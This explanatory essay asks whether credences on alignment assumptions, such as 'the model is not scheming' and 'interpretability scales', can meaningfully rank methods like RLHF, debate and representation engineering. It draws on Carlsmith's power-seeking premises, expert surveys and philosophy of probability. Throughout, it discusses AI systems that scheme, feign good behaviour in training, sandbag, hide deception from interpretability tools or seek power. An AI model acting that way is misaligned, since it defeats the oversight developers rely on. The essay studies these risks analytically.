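# Are probabilities on alignment assumptions meaningful when experts disagree?

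## What does it mean to weight an alignment assumption by its probability?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and above all to keep very capable systems from causing catastrophic harm. Developers already train many large language models with one alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. Other methods are less established. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns of activity inside a neural network that are associated with a concept such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.

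None of these methods works unconditionally. RLHF makes a model safer only if people can recognise good outputs and the second model copies their judgement faithfully. An alignment assumption is a statement like this, which must be true for a given method to work as intended. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven methods against seven "failure modes", meaning conditions under which a method has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They found that every method was subject to at least one. For example, all but one of the methods depend on the model's good behaviour in training continuing in new situations.

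Every alignment method depends on uncertain assumptions, so a natural way to choose between methods is to favour the one whose assumptions are most probable. But experts give these assumptions very different probabilities. A ranking based on those probabilities might be informative about the methods, or it might only reflect the outlook of whoever supplied the numbers.

### Two assumptions

The first assumption, N, is that the model is not scheming. Scheming means behaving well in training or testing as a strategy for gaining power or pursuing hidden goals later. RLHF needs N because a scheming model shows its raters what they want to see, so training has nothing to correct. Many other methods need N too. Dung and Mai conclude that a strong, early tendency to scheme could defeat every method they reviewed except debate and Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does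 not act.

The other assumption, I, is "interpretability scales to stronger models". Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network is computing from its internal activity. Representation engineering depends on such readings staying accurate as models grow more capable. The readings could fail if important behaviours have no stable internal representation, a possibility Dung and Mai mention. They still judge that representation engineering will probably work on systems of any ability, because it detects the circuits that drive a behaviour. They come close to taking I for granted, whereas many people would first want to assign it a probability.

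### The weighting procedure

The number in question is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. To score a method, an assessor lists its assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, gives a credence to A₁, then a credence to A₂ on the supposition that A₁ is true, then one to A₃ on the supposition that both are true, and so on down the list. Multiplying these gives the probability that all the assumptions hold:

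$$P(A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times \dots \times P(A_n \mid A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_{n-1})$$

The bar means "given". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the usual definition of the probability of A given B, which is the probability of both divided by the probability of B. The product rule follows directly from this definition. The assessor does the same for each method and ranks the methods by score.

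The suppositions matter, as some invented numbers show. Say an assessor gives N a credence of 0.7 and I a credence of 0.5. Representation engineering needs both. RLHF needs N and also needs raters who can tell good outputs from bad, to which the assessor gives 0.6 supposing N. RLHF therefore scores 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If the assessor simply multiplies 0.7 by 0.5, representation engineering scores 0.35 and comes second. But suppose the assessor also thinks that developers with working interpretability tools would notice scheming early and train it away, so that N has a credence of 0.9 given I. Then representation engineering scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and comes first. (An assessor who started from other credences could of course reverse the order again.)

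The best-known use of this arithmetic in the field concerns a catastrophe rather than a method. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the case for AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones, from the feasibility of building AI systems that plan and understand how power works, through the difficulty of aligning them, to the claim that losing control to them would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's credences were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. A year later, Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Carlsmith also warned that people tend to underestimate how correlated the premises are, because they find it hard to fully imagine the earlier ones being true. In the invented example above, underestimating the correlation was enough by itself to change which method came first.

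Products of this kind shrink quickly as factors are added. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. That part addressed whether a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. It had seven components that each needed a probability. With illustrative values, including 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three claims that rested on evidence, the product was 0.2. For the product to reach 0.95, each component would have needed a probability of about 0.993.

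Barrett and colleagues multiplied the probabilities as if the components were independent, which they admit is doubtful because several components may depend on the same staff and budget. They also tried a more cautious rule, which adds up each component's probability of failure and subtracts the total from 1. The result was negative, so they rounded it up to zero. They list independence as an assumption of this rule too, but the rule holds without it, because the probability that at least one component fails can never exceed the sum of the separate probabilities of failure. The rule therefore gives a safe lower bound on the probability that every component works, though the bound is useless when the probabilities of failure are large. Few people would put N or I anywhere near 99.3%, so for alignment methods they usually will be large.

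### What the score leaves out

The score treats each assumption as true or false and the method as working or not, which is coarse, as the case of debate shows. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that an AI research agent trained by debate is safe. One of its assumptions is that the computation debate speeds up is not sensitive to small changes in the probabilities fed into it. If this assumption fails, the debate procedure returns no answer. The method becomes less useful but stays safe, yet the score drops as much as it would if the failure were dangerous. The sketch also allows the agent a certain fraction of mistakes, because the agent works in a setting where a few errors cannot do great damage. Human judges therefore only have to reward correct answers often enough, which is easier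 than rewarding them every time.

A better quantity would be the method's expected benefit. To calculate it, the assessor would multiply the probability of each combination of assumptions holding and failing by how much the method helps in that case, then add up the results. Seven assumptions give 128 combinations, which is probably why people use the simple product instead.

The length of the list is another problem, and it may be the worst one for a ranking. Barrett and colleagues point out that adding any uncertain claim to an argument lowers its score, so a more thorough argument tends to look weaker. A method whose advocates list ten assumptions at 95% each scores 0.60, slightly below the 0.61 for a method whose advocates list three vague ones at 85% each. Carlsmith worried about the same effect and reworked the six premises into three as a check, again arriving at about 5%. This is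 only somewhat reassuring because, as Carlsmith acknowledges, the first answer was already known when the check was done.

A method can also succeed even if one of its listed assumptions is false. For example, RLHF might produce a well-behaved model even where the raters are often wrong. The product of the assumptions' probabilities is then a lower bound on the method's probability of success, and the gap between the two may be wider for one method than for another. Carlsmith notes a similar limit in his own argument, since catastrophe could arrive by a route outside his six premises.

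A method's score can also leave out whether developers will use it. Scientist AI has among the fewest failure modes in Dung and Mai's comparison, but they expect systems built that way to be substantially less capable for the foreseeable future, so companies will be tempted to use something else. An assessor can account for this by adding the assumption that developers will accept the lower capability. Adding an assumption can't account for how methods combine, however. Dung and Mai give the example of ten methods, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing, where harm follows only if all of them fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. If the methods always fail together, it is one in ten. A mediocre method that fails in unusual circumstances can therefore be more useful to a developer than a better one that duplicates what the developer already has,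 and scores computed one method at a time don't reflect this.

### What N and I have to specify

"The model is not scheming" needs a specified model, training process and definition of scheming before it can be given a probability. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a credence of about 25% that a model will perform well in training in substantial part as a strategy for gaining power for itself or other AIs later. This figure applies to a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and is somewhat better than human level, and that was trained with ordinary pretraining followed by RLHF on varied, long, real-world tasks. The probability that a model of that description is not scheming is therefore about 75%. Carlsmith thinks the risk of scheming is higher for more powerful models. The probability of scheming is lower if the definition requires active sabotage, such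 as deliberately underperforming.

The probability someone gives an assumption also depends on how its terms are defined. *Scheming AIs* counts a model as a schemer only if it has a motive of gaining power. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) calls a model a schemer if it behaves as its developers intend when it believes it is in training or under evaluation, and pursues its own goals when it believes it is not, whether or not those goals involve power. A model that cuts corners whenever it thinks nobody is looking, but has no further ambition, is a schemer only under the 2026 definition. Someone who expects such models to be common should give N a much lower credence under that wider definition, even though their expectations about models are the same.

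Choosing the class of models is hard because a new model might belong with "language models trained by RLHF", "models trained on long tasks", or "models from this developer", and each class may suggest a different probability. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, gives the example of how long a person will live, where the right class seems to depend on all the relevant evidence, but it is unclear what counts as relevant without already appealing to probabilities. The probability for a typical member of a class also differs from the probability for the whole class. If each of twenty models independently has a 95% chance of not scheming, the chance that none of them schemes is only 36%.

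The statement also needs a date. Carlsmith's six credences are for 2070, and they would be higher for later dates. Assumption I needs at least as much detail. It should specify which tools must work, how reliably, by when, and on how much stronger models than today's. As worded, it could fairly be read as "interpretability will one day help somewhat with stronger models" or as "by 2030, tools will detect deception in the strongest models nine times out of ten", and one person could reasonably give the first reading 95% and the second 10%. However, Carlsmith notes that overly exact wording can exclude scenarios that ought to count.

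Buhl and colleagues call scheming "hard to conceptualise and formalise" and instead rely on evidence for a narrower condition, that the model is not passing up substantial reward during training. They do not yet know how to obtain that evidence robustly, but it is at least clearer what a probability assigned to this condition refers to.

### Three things "objective" could mean

Suppose an assessor has worded everything carefully and produced a ranking. Calling the ranking objective would give it more authority. Douglas (2004), in *The irreducible complexity of objectivity*, observes that the various uses of the word share the rhetorical force of "I endorse this and you should too", but distinguishes eight senses of it. Three possibilities matter for probabilities on alignment assumptions.

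An objective probability might match a physical chance, a feature of the world that does not depend on what anyone thinks, like the chance that a radium atom decays within a year. This is hard to apply to N, because once developers have trained a particular model, it either is scheming or is not, and the chance is 1 or 0. Before training there may be a real chance, because training involves randomness, but estimating it by repetition would mean training the same frontier model many times. Credences can still be useful when chances are unknown, and accepting credences does not require rejecting chances. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, Lewis treats probability as "the measure of reasonable partial belief" while also allowing for objective chance.

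Alternatively, the objective probability might be the credence that the evidence supports. Climenhaga, in *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief*, argues that there is a mind-independent degree to which one statement supports another. On that view, an assessor can be wrong about the probability of N, just as they can be wrong about a sum. But the axioms of probability don't determine the correct value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can use them to derive new probabilities from given ones, but they barely constrain the ones we start with. Those starting probabilities are priors, the credences someone holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Two people with different priors can look at the same experiment, obey every axiom and still disagree about N.

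"Objective" might also mean that all competent assessors would agree. Barrett and colleagues aim for something close to this when they propose replacing human experts with a panel of language models, so that others can reproduce the probabilities. Reproducibility is useful, especially when a system's developer also judges its safety. But reproducible probabilities can still be wrong, since models with similar training data could easily agree on a wrong answer.

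One might instead suspect that the ranking is not objective in any of these ways and reflects only the assessor's worldview, the background beliefs and habits of judgment that shape a person's credences on many questions at once. For example, someone who expects any capable agent to seek power will give N a low credence and rank every method that needs it lower, while someone who sees language models as elaborate imitators of their training data will give N a high credence and rank the same methods higher. If so, multiplying by the credence only puts a number on an opinion the assessor already held.

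Worldview may also affect an earlier step, the choice of which assumptions to list. Dung and Mai mark debate as free of the scheming problem, citing formal results in which honest strategies win. Buhl and colleagues claim a guarantee for debate only if the model does not deliberately underperform in training, which a schemer might do. An assessor who followed Dung and Mai would leave N out of debate's score, while one who followed Buhl and colleagues would include an assumption very close to N.

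Carlsmith supplies some of the best evidence for the suspicion. With low and high values for the six premises, the 5% estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and the central figure moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations were salient. Carlsmith adds that the people they discuss these questions with most are "heavily selected for being concerned about them". But this is evidence about how unstable one estimate of one risk is. A ranking depends only on which of two scores is larger, so it may stay the same when a bad mood lowers both.

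## How far apart are experts on these assumptions?

### Interpretability

In September 2026, CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion to all sentient beings, polled people on controversial questions in alignment. One statement came close to denying assumption I: "Deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviours from mechanistic interpretability tools". (Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the steps of a network's computation.) On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where AI risk is a common topic, 84% of voters agreed. A panel of 14 researchers, who answered privately on a scale from -5 (strong disagreement) to +5 (strong agreement), averaged only +0.4.

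The panellists were more divided than their average suggests. Their answers had a standard deviation of 2.6, compared with about 3.2 if answers were spread evenly over all eleven points of the scale. The average's slight lean towards agreement also means little with so few panellists, because one of them moving from +4 to -4 would have taken it below zero.

Neither group is a good sample of alignment researchers. CaML warns that its panel is probably more interested in animal welfare and risks of extreme suffering than the field as a whole is. The panel included Raphael Sarfati of Goodfire, an interpretability company, the blogger Scott Alexander, and people from organisations such as Animal Ethics. CaML advertised the public vote on other sites, but people could vote only on the forum. The 15 polls received 1,444 votes, an average of fewer than 100 per poll.

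Respondents also told CaML that they read terms such as "suffering", "consciousness" and "neglected" in different ways. On the interpretability statement, one panellist expected deceptive AIs to succeed only if developers applied strong training pressure or gave the AI a lot of influence over training, and another thought the answer depended on the specifics. CaML could not tell whether a middle vote meant "about even" or "no idea". Votes also don't correspond to particular probabilities. Someone who is 80% sure that deceptive AIs will usually evade the tools might vote +3, and so might someone who is certain that a few of them will. The survey is therefore good evidence that people disagree about I, but weak evidence of how far apart their probabilities are.

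Two prominent figures apparently disagreed about I in 2025. In April, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that recent advances had given interpretability a real chance of success, and set Anthropic a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. In May, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. Current tools leave part of a network's activity unexplained, so a search could miss deception. Nanda still wanted interpretability as one safeguard among several. By the end of the year, his team had moved from reverse-engineering networks as completely as possible to narrower, more practical projects.

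Amodei and Nanda could both be right. A tool might find most problems in a model and still miss deception, which may be the problem that matters most for a method that relies on I. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains why people hope such tools could detect deception too. A misaligned system may behave well to pass its tests, but the internal algorithms that produce deceptive and honest behaviour should differ, so a good enough reading of the internals would tell them apart. The same document adds that developers would need high confidence in such a reading before making it a major part of the case for a system's safety. A less reliable reading could still speed up alignment research.

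Neither Amodei nor Nanda gave a probability for I in these statements. Both would presumably give it a high probability if it means only that tools will help with stronger models. If it means that tools will catch nearly every deceptive model, Nanda would give it a low probability, and Amodei's stated goal does not commit him to a high one.

### Scheming

Researchers have estimated the probability of scheming, the opposite of assumption N. In 2023, Carlsmith put it at about 25% for a capable RLHF-trained model, supposing also that developers would lack interpretability tools strong enough to help them detect or prevent scheming. This makes the figure awkward to use in the weighting procedure, because an assessor scoring representation engineering needs the probability of N if I is true, and Carlsmith's implied 75% for N is closer to the probability if I is false.

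More recently, in *How will we update about scheming?*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) also put the chance that the first AIs able to make top human experts obsolete are scheming at about 25%, and asked how far later evidence would move that figure. The match with Carlsmith's number is less impressive than it looks, because Greenblatt's estimate covers whichever systems first reach that level of ability, whatever training and safeguards their developers use, while Carlsmith's covers one kind of training. Someone who expects developers to take extra precautions, but also expects the systems to be much more capable, could accept both figures or neither.

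Much of the case for expecting scheming rests on what critics call a counting argument. If behaving well in training is a good way for a model to gain power later, then a model with almost any long-term goal has a reason to do it, whether the goal is to cover the world in solar panels or to collect every stamp ever printed. The goals that produce good behaviour without scheming are much more specific. So if training gives a model some goal that leads to good performance, far more of the possible goals involve scheming.

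Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same kind of reasoning would lead to a false conclusion about neural networks in general. A large network can fit its training data in a vast number of ways, most of which would give nonsense on new data. Counting them would lead us to expect trained networks to fail on almost all new data, yet they usually do well, because training favours some solutions over others. Belrose and Pope concluded that counting goals provides no evidence for scheming, and put the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

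The reply is convincing against an argument that only counts possible goals, but it does not justify a probability as low as 0.1%. When an argument fails, people should return to whatever they would have believed without it, and for many that would be well above 0.1%. Carlsmith had also already accepted that pressures in training could outweigh the number of possible goals. His example was that a schemer has to spend effort on planning for later that another model could spend on the task. But he also thought that turning a model into a schemer might sometimes be the easiest way for training to improve its performance, which does not depend on counting goals. The remaining disagreement is about how strong these pressures are.

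Estimates of 25% and 0.1% differ by a factor of 250, but a method's score uses the probability of N, which is 0.75 on the first estimate and 0.999 on the second. Moving from the first to the second raises the score of any method that needs N by only a third, if nothing else changes. That can still change a ranking. Suppose RLHF's other assumptions have a probability of 0.6 given N, and a rival method that does not need N scores 0.50. RLHF then ranks below the rival on Carlsmith's estimate, with a score of 0.45, and above it on Belrose and Pope's, with 0.60. Two methods that both need N would normally keep their order. The full factor of 250 does matter, though, to someone estimating how likely a method is to fail because of scheming.

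Some experts doubt that AI systems will have their own goals, and they should put N close to 1. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives, while 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs. Experts were also divided in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts rated risks over several rounds and saw summaries of each other's views. In their comments, some considered deceptive capabilities already well demonstrated, while others thought that AI lacks true goals, so any harm would come from human values that training had imprinted on it.

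Field's results also suggest that people can disagree much more about the overall danger than about the premise closest to scheming. On a five-point scale, safety researchers rated the emergence of self-preservation drives 3.71 on average, compared with 3.35 for academics and 3.36 for people in industry. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, the averages were 1.57 for safety researchers, 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The gap was also large on the claim that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, which averaged 1.29 among safety researchers and 2.93 among academics.

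These comparisons are shaky. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. Their averages are all multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven of them answered these questions. Agreeing that such drives will emerge also doesn't mean agreeing about scheming, because a model could have a drive to preserve itself without pretending to be aligned.

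### Six premises and many assessors

Surveys more often ask about catastrophe as a whole. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared answers from language models with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The researchers' median estimate was 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The models' answers varied a fifth as much, so a panel of models like the one Barrett and colleagues propose could produce a fairly stable estimate even when human experts disagree widely.

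*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) separated the variation in forecasts of AI progress into disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty, and found that the two sources each accounted for roughly half of the total. If the same were true of alignment assumptions, the choice of assessor would matter about as much as the assessor's own uncertainty.

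Other people have given their own probabilities for the six premises of Carlsmith's argument, so we can see which premises they disagree about. An overall probability of catastrophe wouldn't show this. Open Philanthropy, the funder that employed Carlsmith, collected outside reviews of the report and published twelve of them, by reviewers who included philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. Ten gave a definite probability for each of the first five premises, and nine of those ten also gave one for the sixth. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, then asked 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, for their probabilities. They worked alone in September 2022, then discussed the questions with each other and with further superforecasters, and gave final answers in May 2023. The table gives all the probabilities as percentages, each assuming the earlier premises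 are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Ten reviewers: range (median) | Superforecasters alone, 2022: range | Superforecasters, 2023: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power | 65 | 10–90 (65) | 5–91.5 | 80 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80 | 20–90 (80) | 20–100 | 90 |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40 | 0.1–80 (57.5) | 5–100 | 58 |
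| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65 | 10–95 (64) | 0.001–100 | 25 |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40 | 0.5–95 (57) | 0–70 | 5 |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95 | 50–98 (90) | 0.1–100 | 40 |
| Overall | 5 | 0.00002–65 (2.75) | 0–20 | 1 |

The superforecasters' highest overall estimate in 2022 came from someone who answered "20% or around 0%". The ten reviewers do not include Nate Soares, who grouped the premises differently and put the overall probability above 77%. If he is included, the highest reviewer's estimate is nearly four million times the lowest.

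The premises' probabilities are multiplied together, so a natural measure of the spread on each premise is the highest answer divided by the lowest. Among the ten reviewers, this ratio is 800 for premise 3, 190 for premise 5, and below 10 for the others. Both large ratios are due to one philosopher, David Thorstad, who wanted a better argument that capable agents would tend to seek power and doubted that humanity would lose power permanently. Without his answers, the ratio is about 5 for both premises, and the widest disagreements are over premises 1 and 4, at 9 and 9.5. One software engineer's answer of 10% accounts for most of the spread on premise 4. With ten reviewers, which premise shows the most disagreement depends heavily on who the reviewers are.

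The superforecasters disagreed most about the last three premises. On premise 4, one estimated 0.001% and another 100%. The ten whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts also disagreed, with overall estimates ranging from 0% to 15%.

Premise 3 is the closest to an alignment assumption because it concerns how hard it is to build systems that do not seek power. Carlsmith gave it 40% because he believed that fully aligning a system would be very difficult but doubted that developers need to go that far, since selecting strongly against visible power-seeking in training might remove much of the problem, and a system could only fool its developers if it had a particular pattern of incentives and nobody caught it. The superforecasters were more pessimistic about alignment and gave this premise 58%, but their overall estimate of the risk of catastrophe was a fifth of Carlsmith's, mainly because they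 expected people to contain the damage.

The pattern is even clearer among the reviewers, three of whom gave similar probabilities for premise 3 but very different overall estimates. The software engineer gave the premise 80% and put the overall risk at 2%. The forecaster Eli Lifland and the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo both gave it 75%, but their overall estimates were 30% and 65%. An assessor's overall probability of catastrophe is therefore a poor guide to how they would weight alignment assumptions. This also limits what we can learn from comparing broad camps, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, where a sceptical group put the risk at 0.12% and a concerned group at 20%.

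Some of the disagreement is about philosophy rather than AI. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), a commentary on the superforecasters' numbers, describes premise 6 as largely a question of philosophy and ethics. The superforecasters gave it 40% and Carlsmith gave it 95%, a difference that alone would make the product of their probabilities less than half of his. The forecasts changed his views only somewhat. He found few of the written arguments persuasive and was unsure how much to defer to forecasters on such long-term questions. He compared himself to experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament who still disagreed with superforecasters after debating them.

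Experts and superforecasters agree on other questions. In a survey from May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* found that both groups thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050. This is consistent with the superforecasters' probabilities for Carlsmith's premises, which were lowest for the step from serious damage to humanity permanently losing power.

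The ten reviewers ordered the premises differently. If they had agreed on the order, their large differences in probability would matter less for a ranking. Each of the first five premises got the lowest probability from at least one reviewer. For example, Nanda gave the lowest probability to strong incentives, Lifland to the technology being feasible by 2070, and Kokotajlo to alignment being difficult. Kendall's W, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). For the ten reviewers and the first five premises, it is about 0.10, which is also the average for ten people who order five things at random.

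Adding premise 6 raises the figure to 0.28 for the nine reviewers who answered it, because most of them gave it their highest probability. But premise 6 ranked fourth out of six by the superforecasters' medians, so they did not share the reviewers' one clear point of agreement. Ten people are too few to rule out a weak shared ordering, and some of the orderings depend on tiny differences (Nanda gave three premises 63%, 64% and 65%). Orderings of methods may also be more stable than orderings of premises, because many methods share assumptions.

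Even a single assessor's probabilities don't always multiply to that assessor's overall estimate. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. One superforecaster's multiply to 0.4%, but their overall estimate was 15%. The group's 2023 medians multiply to 0.2%, compared with an overall median of 1%. Some of the gap could come from routes to catastrophe outside the six premises, and medians need not multiply to the median of the products. Still, an assessor who ranked alignment methods by multiplying such numbers could get a ranking they would reject if they compared the methods directly.

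## Does a probability nobody can check mean anything?

### Credences as bets

Nobody can yet establish for certain whether a capable model is scheming, so nobody can compare a credence of 75% in N with the truth, but the number can still mean something. In the subjective account of probability, which the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s, a credence is a fact about the person who holds it, and the bets they would accept show what it is. Someone has a credence of 75% in N if they would be equally willing to buy or sell, for $75, a ticket that pays $100 if N is true.

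Cash bets are a poor way to measure credence in N, because $100 might be worthless if a scheming model took control of the economy. A person who thought scheming likely might therefore pay very little for a ticket that pays out in that case. Ramsey's *Truth and probability* (1931) avoids this problem by first measuring how much a person values different outcomes, using gambles on things the person does not care about in themselves, such as a coin toss. It then infers credences from choices that involve things the person does care about. Surveys of AI experts instead ask for a number directly.

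Credences are incoherent if they break the rules of probability. A bookmaker can offer someone with incoherent credences a set of bets that each look fair to that person but together lose money however things turn out. Philosophers call such a set a Dutch book. In the simplest example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone has 51% credence in both a statement and its denial. Suppose an assessor gives N 75% on one page of a survey and scheming 35% on the next. The bookmaker sells the assessor a $100 ticket on N for $75 and another on scheming for $35. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the assessor pays $110, gets $100 back and loses $10 either way. If the two credences added up to less than 100%, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the assessor instead.

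Ignoring the correlation between assumptions leads to the same trouble. Take again the assessor who gives I a credence of 0.5, and gives N 0.9 if I is true. These commit the assessor to 0.45 for both assumptions together. If the assessor instead multiplies 0.5 by an overall credence of 0.7 in N, the result is 0.35, and the bookmaker can offer these three bets:

| What the assessor does | N and I both true | I true, N false | I false |
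|---|---|---|---|
| Sells for $35 a ticket that pays $100 if both are true | −$65 | +$35 | +$35 |
| Buys for $90 a ticket that pays $100 if N is true, with a refund if I is false | +$10 | −$90 | $0 |
| Buys for $45 a ticket that pays $90 if I is true | +$45 | +$45 | −$45 |
| Total | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 |

Ramsey and de Finetti both saw incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, and the assessor in the table has in effect put two prices on the same thing. The money is not really the problem, because the assessor could refuse to bet, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same bets in reverse would guarantee a profit.

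Coherence doesn't require much, however. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved that no set of bets at coherent prices can guarantee a loss. An assessor who gives N 5% would pay $5 for a ticket on N and $95 for one on scheming, while an assessor who gives N 95% would pay $95 and $5. Each would spend $100 and get back exactly $100. Yet in the earlier comparison between RLHF and a rival that does not need N, the first would rank the rival higher and the second would rank RLHF higher. No Dutch book can show that either is wrong. Ramsey did not expect one to. He called consistency the "lesser logic" and distinguished it from a larger logic, which concerns how well our ways of forming beliefs fit the world.

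### Does the evidence support exactly one credence?

Ramsey was arguing against the economist John Maynard Keynes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*, Keynes held that probability is an objective relation between propositions, which is also Climenhaga's view. Ramsey denied that we perceive any such relation.

Philosophers still argue about a version of this question, which is whether a body of evidence always supports exactly one credence in a given statement (uniqueness) or sometimes supports several (permissivism).

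Roger White defended uniqueness in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005), partly with a thought experiment. If the evidence allowed a rational person either to believe N or to disbelieve it, a researcher could skip the evidence and take a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random. Both taking the pill and studying the evidence would lead to a belief that the evidence allows, so it is hard to see why studying it would be a better way to reach the truth. White finds this absurd and takes it as a reason to reject permissivism.

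Thomas Kelly replied in *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2013) that uniqueness is very demanding about exact credences. If one well-informed person is 70% confident that a candidate will win an election and another is 71% confident, uniqueness implies that at least one of them is unreasonable, which is hard to believe. Kelly also thought people can reasonably differ in how much they care about believing truths compared with avoiding errors, so one person might believe a claim while another suspends judgement.

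Miriam Schoenfield answered the argument about the pill more directly in *Permission to Believe* (2014). People have different standards for forming beliefs from evidence, and someone who trusts their own standards will expect those standards to lead to the truth more often than a random pill would. They therefore have a reason to study the evidence, even if someone with other standards could rationally reach another conclusion. Schoenfield applied this to beliefs that depend on upbringing. On this view, a researcher who realises that they would have given N a different credence if they had trained at another laboratory does not automatically have to abandon their own.

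Suppose Carlsmith, who puts the probability of scheming at 25%, and Belrose and Pope, who put it at 0.1%, have the same evidence and mean the same thing by "scheming." If uniqueness is true, that evidence supports only one credence, so at least one side has misjudged it. Neither side can prove that its credence is the correct one, and each has some reason to doubt its own on learning that equally informed people disagree. If permissivism is true, the same evidence can support more than one credence, so both might be rational.

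Kelly's example doesn't extend to much larger gaps. It is easy to accept that evidence can't separate 70% from 71%, but much harder to accept that the same evidence supports both 25% and 0.1%. Schoenfield's view could allow the larger gap if the two sides' standards were different enough. But then a ranking of alignment methods would partly reflect the standards of whoever made it, which is close to the original worry about worldviews.

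### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Both views assume that there is a substantial body of evidence to interpret. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that there is one for AI catastrophe. In July 2024 they published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a probability has no authority by itself. If someone announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, we would ask for the evidence. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom on the basis of a probability owes them an explanation of it, and that no available method can provide one.

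The usual method is to generalise from past cases, which runs into the reference class problem. For car accidents, an insurer's choice of which drivers count as similar might change the estimate by only about 20%. The choice matters more in politics. In 2015, a Greek exit from the euro could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these cases about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

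A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists can extrapolate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming it matches the brain's. Narayanan and Kapoor find this assumption far shakier than those about asteroids, and it has no bearing on loss of control.

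That leaves forecasters' own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. The participants' written reasons were mostly ordinary speculation. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to work on it.

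A forecaster might instead ask to be trusted because of past successes. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G predict different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F reports all of them accurately, but G never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance that F outscores G on the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability assigned to what actually happened. With the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, it would take about a trillion.

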